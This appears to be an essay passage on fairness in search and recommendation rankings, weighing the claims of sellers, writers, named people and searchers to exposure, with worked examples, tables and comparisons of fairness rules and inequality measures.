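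Laws and contracts create some rights before any ranking is made, such as the right to have a search engine delist an old report. Other prior rights may have no legal basis. In *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that people who have built up an audience on a platform in good faith have a legitimate interest in continuing to reach it. This seems right for a musician whose followers suddenly stop seeing her songs. But the longer a platform protects existing audiences, the less attention remains for newcomers who are just as good. A contract gives a merchant who pays for promotion a claim against the site that took the money, but not against rival sellers, who never agreed to give up exposure.

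Under the fitness principle, a page about a rare disease should reach the few people who have it, because they can make the best use of it. If it doesn't reach them, the patients have the strongest complaint. Fitness is therefore a good reason to care about searchers, but it does little to show that the page's author deserves more exposure.

### Speakers and willing listeners

Freedom of speech might give writers a claim that doesn't depend on contribution or disadvantage. Joshua Cohen and Archon Fung, who write on democracy and online speech, defend a right to a fair opportunity for expression but deny that it includes a right to have others listen. Lazar disagrees, arguing that when a platform distributes something as scarce as attention among moral equals, justice is at stake, and each speaker has at least a defeasible right to be heard by some appropriate audience. Other considerations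 can outweigh this right, and speakers can lose it through what they say.

Lazar compares reaching an audience to getting a job. Following the philosopher John Rawls, he thinks success can fairly depend on talent and effort but not on morally irrelevant factors. On this view, speakers have a claim to a fair chance of reaching an audience, which differs from a claim to exposure in proportion to relevance. Lazar also distinguishes acknowledgement, which people owe one another as members of the same moral community, from sustained attention, which is a sign of esteem beyond that minimum. A music app could apply this distinction by playing every new song to a hundred likely listeners, then using their reactions to decide how much more exposure it gets.

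Lazar accepts that a claim to help in reaching an audience is generally weaker than a claim against interference. Platforms can show people a page but can't make them read it. *Listeners' Choices* (Grimmelmann, 2019) describes speech as a matching problem, in which speakers choose listeners and listeners choose speakers, and argues that US First Amendment doctrine gives priority to the audience by consistently honouring listeners' choices. If a writer's claim extends only to people who want to read their work, relevance is a reasonable measure of how far it extends, but it doesn't settle which of two writers a willing reader should see first.

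### Rankings for searchers alone

Some people would reject all of these claims and say a search engine owes its results only to searchers. Searchers asked the question, and if the answers get worse they may go elsewhere, leaving no attention for providers to share. Providers can advertise if they want more visitors. Singh and Joachims partly agree, since they doubt that library books should have strong rights when someone searches for one.

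The library example is persuasive partly because the reader wants a particular book. Only that book is relevant, so allocating exposure in proportion to relevance would also put it first. The views conflict only when several items would meet the reader's need.

Suppose two plumbers are equally good, and a site always lists the same one first. Searchers lose nothing, but on the attention curve from the job applicants' example, the second plumber always gets 37% less attention. Someone who thinks the site owes its results only to searchers can't explain why the second plumber would have a complaint, even if the site's owner chose the other one as a favour to a friend. They might object to the favouritism but not to the unequal exposure, which would still allow a neutral rule such as alphabetical order. That rule would have the same effect on a plumber called Young as the owner's favouritism,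 while alternating the two names would avoid it without making searchers worse off.

Searchers' interests alone also give a reason to share exposure. Tu and colleagues note that giving each searcher the best list available at that moment can encourage monopoly, which may leave later searchers worse off. But this reason applies only while sharing exposure helps future searchers, however unfairly providers are treated.

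### What fairness to items costs searchers

Fairness to items leaves users worse off when they all want the same things. Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg examined how large this loss is and who bears it in *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations* (NeurIPS 2024). In their example, each user sees one of two items. If half the users love the first item and half love the second, the system can show everyone their favourite and still give both items a fair share of exposure. If everyone prefers the first, any exposure for the second makes some user worse off. For example, if users value the first item at 0.9 and the second at 0.1, showing each item half the time reduces the average value from 0.9 to 0.5.

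They then built a test recommender for arXiv, a website where researchers post papers. They used 14,307 computer science papers posted in 2020 and 20,512 researchers who had also posted earlier papers, and estimated each researcher's interest in a new paper from its similarity to their own work. These estimates helped predict which papers the researchers later cited. Without a rule to protect papers, more than 47% had almost no chance of reaching any reader.

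Greenwood and colleagues measured fairness to papers by how well the worst-off paper did, and fairness to readers by how well the worst-off reader did. In samples of 200 papers and 500 readers, they could guarantee the worst-off paper about 90% of the best achievable result with a fairly small loss for the worst-off reader. Raising the guarantee from 90% to 100% caused readers a much larger loss. Readers with similar interests also lost more than a mixed group did, because they wanted the same papers. Greenwood and colleagues therefore recommend applying fairness rules to the whole population of users, not separately within each community.

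In theory, the rules can be especially bad for new readers. Suppose half the existing readers value paper A at 1 and paper C at almost 0, the other half have the opposite tastes, and everyone values paper B at 0.1. To give B any exposure, the system must show it to someone. It has no data on new readers, so it uses the average and estimates that they value A and C at about 0.5 each. An existing reader shown B would get a tenth of the value of their favourite, while a new reader would appear to get a fifth. The system therefore shows B to new readers, though each of them probably values A or C at 1 and loses just as much as an existing reader would.

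Greenwood and colleagues didn't find this extra harm in their arXiv test. When they hid the histories of 10% of the readers, the worst-off readers' recommendations were already so poor that protecting papers made little difference on average, which is hardly reassuring. They also describe earlier research suggesting that the harm from item fairness falls mostly on users with flexible tastes, which gives people a reason to pretend to be pickier than they are.

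The study assumed that a good match benefits the paper and the reader equally, and it gave each reader only one recommendation. It guaranteed exposure to each paper rather than to each author, so a researcher who posted ten papers got ten guarantees.

Healy's related concern in *Shuffling a Few Stalls in a Crowded Bazaar* (2024) is that research on fair ranking has concentrated on the people who provide documents and may overlook how protected groups of searchers use search engines. An average loss can hide large differences between searchers. The 0.4% loss from equal exposure in the job applicants' example is an average over employers, some of whom read further down the list than others. An employer who reads only the first profile sees a candidate with relevance 0.81 half the time and 0.78 the other half, a loss of 1.9%. If people with little time, poor eyesight or limited fluency in the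 language tend to read only the top result, they will lose more than others when rankings are made fair to providers.

### Six things an objective must state

Ekstrand and colleagues organise the choices in fair ranking partly by asking for whom a system should be fair, how, and on what time scale. The cases of sellers, writers and subjects call for more detail. A complete objective would state:

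1. Whose benefit counts. This means naming the people or organisations with a claim, not everyone who gains.
2. The weight and sign for each of them. Exposure may help one person and harm another.
3. How benefit depends on exposure. Twice the exposure may bring less than twice the benefit.
4. How a person's items combine. Adding them up rewards copying, and averaging them can penalise variety.
5. The period over which fairness applies. This could be one list, a day or a year.
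6. How to settle conflicts between providers, subjects and searchers.

The same kind of exposure can be good for some people and bad for others. Leshchikova, Kuskova and colleagues (2026), in *Signed Exposure*, studied AI agents that start conversations on their users' behalf, which some recipients welcome and others don't. They used a survey of 2,499 people on a dating platform, in which women were less willing than men to talk to another person's agent. If a system contacted the most willing 10% of each sex, women would get about 1.7 times as much unwanted contact per person as men. To equalize unwanted contact, it would have to contact women only 70% as often as men.

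Equal contact and equal unwanted contact are therefore incompatible whenever the most willing people in one group are less willing than those in the other. The choice between them had little effect on the number of welcome contacts, which equal contact reduced by at most 2.3% compared with choosing the most willing people regardless of sex. Leshchikova and colleagues also show that when inaccurate data make a system's estimates less reliable for one group, the system may contact more people in that group but choose them less well, which looks like an increase in the group's exposure.

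The third choice is partly moral. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) treats equality of exposure, equality of impact and equality of opportunity for creators as different normative commitments. Wintein and Heilmann add that nobody's claim can be more than fully satisfied. If Abram has a claim to 20 and Romeo gives him 30, the extra 10 is a gift. Similarly, once a candidate has as many interviews as they can attend, more exposure does not satisfy their claim any further.

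### A shop, a news search and a search for a name

The table fills in the list for an online shop, a news search, and a search for a private person's name. Other answers would be reasonable, but each cell needs an answer.

| | Shop | News search | Search for a name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose benefit | Sellers, however many accounts they have | Writers, publishers and private people in the story | The person named |
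| Weight and sign | 1 for the seller who would get the order | 1 each for the writer and publisher, negative for a private person whom the story harms | Positive or negative for each page, as the person reports |
| How benefit depends on exposure | Rises with views by shoppers who could buy | Rises with views, which count for less as the story ages | A single view by an employer may do most of the harm |
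| How items combine | Chance that at least one of the seller's listings suits the shopper | Separate stories count, rewrites don't | Each page counts separately |
| Period | A month, within one type of product | The hours or days when people want the story | Every list |
| Conflicts | Safety warnings first, then equal treatment of sellers, costing shoppers at most 2% | Private people first, then equal shares for writers, with at least 30% for each publisher | Privacy first, unless the public needs to know |

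The shop counts views for every seller, though sellers want different things. Tu and colleagues point out that even a single brand may want attention for a new product and sales for an old one. The shop could ask sellers what they want, but they would have a reason to exaggerate, and the shop would have trouble checking their answers. The 2% limit keeps the loss to shoppers small. It would allow equal exposure for two groups of products as close in relevance as the six job applicants, but not for groups whose relevance differs widely.

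For news, the minimum for publishers settles the conflict between equal exposure for writers and equal exposure for publishers. In the four-article example, Ana, Ben and Chloe get a third each, so the Herald gets 33% through Chloe's article. This is above the 30% minimum, so the minimum has no effect. If the Courier hired two more writers with an article each, equal shares would give Chloe and the Herald only 20%. The minimum would raise this to 30% and reduce the share of each of the Courier's four writers from 20% to 17.5%. Readers who value a second outlet may think this reduction worthwhile.

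A search for a name needs different treatment because sharing exposure among pages does little to protect the person named. Suppose someone applies for five jobs, all five employers search for the applicant's name, and 60% of people who see a damaging page at the top of the results read it. The chance that at least one employer reads it is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%. If the page alternates at the top with a harmless one, and nobody reads the damaging page when the harmless one is on top, the chance is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The page has lost half its exposure, but the applicant is still very likely to lose at least one chance of a job because of it. The objective therefore has to specify, for each page, whether employers should see it at all.

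Who fills in the last row matters as much as its contents. Lazar argues that whoever governs public communication needs the authority to do so, even if they distribute attention fairly. A shop can probably set its own limit on losses to shoppers, because they can buy elsewhere. It is less clear that a private search company should decide alone when the public's interest in a person's past outweighs that person's privacy.

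### Proportional, equal or worst-off-first

Once an objective specifies the claimants, a system still needs a rule for dividing exposure among them. Li and colleagues identify three common principles: exposure in proportion to merit, equal exposure for groups, and priority for the worst-off providers. Suppose a shop has one display slot and three sellers, whose listings have relevance 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. Shoppers who see a listing buy it if they find it relevant.

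| Rule | Exposure of the three sellers | Sales for each per 100 shoppers | Total sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always show the most relevant | 100%, 0%, 0% | 80, 0, 0 | 80 |
| Proportional to relevance | 50%, 37.5%, 12.5% | 40, 22.5, 2.5 | 65 |
| Equal exposure | 33% each | 26.7, 20, 6.7 | 53 |
| Put the seller with fewest sales first | 16%, 21%, 63% | 12.6 each | 38 |

The last row shows why the definition of benefit matters. If benefit means exposure, helping the worst-off seller as much as possible leads to equal exposure. If it means sales, the same principle gives nearly two-thirds of the exposure to the product that the fewest people want, and total sales fall by more than half compared with always showing the best product.

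One formula covers all four rules. Let t be a number that sets how much priority worse-off sellers get, and choose the exposures that maximise the sum, over all sellers, of

Sales ^ (1 − t) / (1 − t)

With one slot, the solution makes each seller's exposure proportional to Relevance ^ ((1 − t) / t). When t is close to 0, nearly all the exposure goes to the most relevant listing. At t = 0.5, exposure is proportional to relevance. As t approaches 1, exposure becomes equal across sellers, and when t is very large, sales become equal. In this simple case, these rules differ only in how much priority they give to sellers who are doing badly.

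In *The Attention Market*, Xu, Chu and colleagues (2026) use a more general formula with two settings to cover several fairness rules. One of these rules, "proportional fairness", takes its name from economics and is equivalent to the product rule that Saito and Joachims use. Despite its name, it produces equal exposure in the example, not exposure proportional to relevance. Xu and colleagues also compared five existing fair-ranking methods in more than 20 combinations of data and ranking model, and the order of the methods varied widely across combinations.

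The rule should follow from the kind of claim. Proportional exposure makes most sense if sellers have earned their exposure through the quality of what they offer. Equal exposure suits people whose claims are equally strong, such as speakers who each deserve a hearing. Worst-off-first suits compensation, as long as the worst-off are doing badly because of a disadvantage. This may not be true of the third seller in the example, who may be selling something that people don't like.

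### Measuring who is worst off

The same choice comes up when researchers measure unfairness. In tests by Li and colleagues, the order of methods changed with an adjustable setting in their inequality measure. At 0, the measure mostly reflects providers who get too little exposure, and at 2 it mostly reflects those who get far more than the rest. For example, a beer recommendation site might have four breweries. One method gives one brewery an exposure of 0.1 and the other three 1.3 each. Another method gives one brewery 2.05 and the other three 0.65 each. Lower scores are fairer. At setting 0, the first method scores 0.38 and the second 0.14, so the second looks better. At setting 2, they score 0.14 and 0.18, so the first looks better.

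One of the real reversals occurred on data from BeerAdvocate, a beer review site, among methods that rearrange a standard recommender's lists and were tuned to keep about 90% of its accuracy. FairRec was the fairest method at settings 0 and 0.5, ElasticRank was the fairest at 1, and PMMF was the fairest at 2. The differences were large. Lower scores are fairer, and FairRec scored 1.4 to PMMF's 11.7 at setting 0, but 13.1 to PMMF's 8.0 at setting 2.

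The scores at setting 0 also roughly indicate how many breweries nobody saw. A brewery with no exposure would make the measure infinite, so Li and colleagues add a tiny amount to every brewery's exposure. With the amount they chose, each 1% of breweries with no exposure adds about 0.28 to the score. PMMF's score therefore suggests that it left roughly 40% of the breweries out of everyone's recommendations, while FairRec left out at most 5%. FairRec was clearly fairer if every brewery has a claim to be seen by someone, but PMMF was fairer if the main worry is that a few breweries will take over the site.

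Neither result shows how the smallest breweries fared. Li and colleagues combined 614 breweries with fewer than ten beers each into a single provider, to avoid having many providers with little data. Together those breweries made more than a fifth of the beers, but they count as one brewery in all of these scores.
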